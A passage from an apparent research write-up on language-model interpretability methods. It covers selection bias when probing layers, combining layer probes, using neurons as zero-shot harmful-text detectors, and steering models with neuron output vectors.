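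It isn't clear that anyone has compared using neuron types to choose layers with simply probing every layer. Probing every layer also takes little compute. One pass through the model produces the activations at every layer, and storing them for one position in each of 1,000 texts takes about 260 megabytes for a 32-layer model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, at 16 bits per number. Training 32 linear probes on them is quick. Neuron types could save more work when each layer takes a lot of compute to test, for example when researchers have to train a separate sparse autoencoder for each one.

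### Why the best layer looks better than it is

If researchers probe several layers, choose the one that scores highest on a test set, and report that score, it will be too high on average.

Suppose none of the layers contains any information about a property, and every probe guesses between two equally common answers. On *n* test items, each probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 items. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The expected accuracy of the best layer is therefore

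50% + 2.07 × 3.54% ≈ 57.3%

| Independent layers tested | 50 test items | 200 test items | 2,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 60.1% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| 32 | 64.6% | 57.3% | 52.3% |

A significance test on the best layer alone doesn't solve the problem. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes by chance is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Trying several token positions makes this worse. Five positions per layer give 160 candidates, and the best would score about 59% on 200 items by chance.

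Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes and their scores are not independent. If 32 layers behave like eight independent ones, the expected best score falls from 57.3% to 55.0%, so the bias is smaller but remains. Researchers usually won't know exactly how correlated their layers are.

The solution is to train the probes on one part of the labelled data, choose the layer on a second part and measure the accuracy of that layer's probe once on a third. Near-duplicates should stay in the same part. If problems from one template appear in both the training and test data, for example, a probe could score well by recognising the template.

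The same precaution is essential when comparing a sweep with a choice based on neuron types. If probes on all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80%, a layer chosen in advance would score 80% on average on 200 items, while the best of 32 independent layers would score about 86%. The sweep would appear to be six points better even though the layer it selected was no more accurate.

Small differences in probe accuracy between layers also mean little. Suppose probes on layers 14 and 15 give different answers on 20 of 200 items. If the probes are equally accurate, the difference in their measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √20 / 200, or about 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point lead for layer 15 would be weak evidence that it is better.

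Neuron types could reduce selection bias a little by narrowing the choice of layers to try. But a researcher who leaves out the wrong layers ends up with a less accurate probe. Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias without leaving any layers out.

### Combining layers

Researchers can combine several layers instead of choosing one. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) uses a nonlinear method to find directions in each layer that predict a concept, then combines the results across layers into a single detector. It uses a similar approach for steering, which means adjusting a model's activations to change its behaviour.

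Combining layers helps most when their errors differ. If three probes are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. Probes on layers 14, 15 and 16 are therefore likely to add less to one another than probes on layers 8, 16 and 27. The stages may be more useful for choosing a varied set like this than for finding a single best layer, though the combined probe still needs separate test data.

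Researchers can also change what the model computes before they probe it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests "prompted probing", which first gives the model a description of the monitoring task. If the prompt ends by asking whether a text is harmful, the model's next token should express that abstract property. Based on the stages, the best layer to probe should then be later than it is without the question. Running the same sweep with and without the question would test this fairly cleanly.

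The study also found that asking the model is a reasonable baseline when compute isn't limited. Probes can do substantially better given enough training data.

### Neurons as detectors

Another option is to choose individual neurons instead of layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this in open models by choosing neurons that seemed relevant to a kind of harmful text and using their activations to detect it. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on each neuron's description, its J-lens readout and the passages that activated it most strongly.

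These detectors are called zero-shot because choosing them takes no labelled examples of the harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

It makes sense that neurons would come between the two. The word "poison" appears in both detective novels and requests for help with a crime, and a neuron can respond to the context as well as the word. But training shaped the neuron for predicting text, so what it detects may not match the distinction a safety team cares about. A trained classifier can learn that distinction from examples and combine evidence from many neurons.

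Choosing neurons by their descriptions also avoids a much larger version of the selection problem. Suppose someone tested all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 200 labelled items. If the neurons were independent of each other and none were related to the label, the best would still score about 67% on average. Shone and Dunlap's method doesn't use scores on labelled items to pick neurons, so it doesn't have this bias. It can have other biases, though. For example, a search that relies on J-lens readouts will tend to overlook neurons in early layers, where the readouts are poor.

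Neuron detectors are probably most useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples yet. Once some labels are available, researchers could train a sparse probe that gives each of the chosen neurons its own weight, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for other concepts.

A detector for rare events also needs a very low false alarm rate. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful messages but also flags 5% of harmless ones, fewer than 2% of the messages it flags will be harmful. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported against random text therefore doesn't show how well neurons would work as monitors. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations have most of its effect, so a high threshold on the relevant pole seems a sensible starting point.

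### Neurons as steering vectors

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, whether or not the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap, who describe each neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts, found that this worked about as well as trained steering methods in their tests. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the choice of layer may matter less for steering than for probing.

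The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how varied the effects can be. It covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. The library's creators pushed the model along each neuron's output vector, first in one direction and then in the other, and asked "Who are you?" Each push changed the stream after the neuron's layer:

new stream = old stream ± α × r × w_out / |w_out|

Here, r is the typical length of the stream at that layer. The researchers started with α = 1.25 and tried weaker pushes if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 7.271 was pushed up.

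These pushes are extreme. At α = 1.25, the added vector is longer than the stream. If the two are at right angles, the next normalisation shrinks the stream's existing contents to about 62% of their usual size. So the reply doesn't show that neuron 7.271 normally represents smallpox. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful baseline, because some might produce strange personas too. The replies are also somewhat unstable. When the creators reran 580 clear personas in three different batches, 536 reproduced.

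In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. He also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary neurons may not do the same. Still, if a neuron's vector makes a model more cautious at one strength, researchers need to test it again before relying on it at double the strength or in combination with a second neuron's vector.
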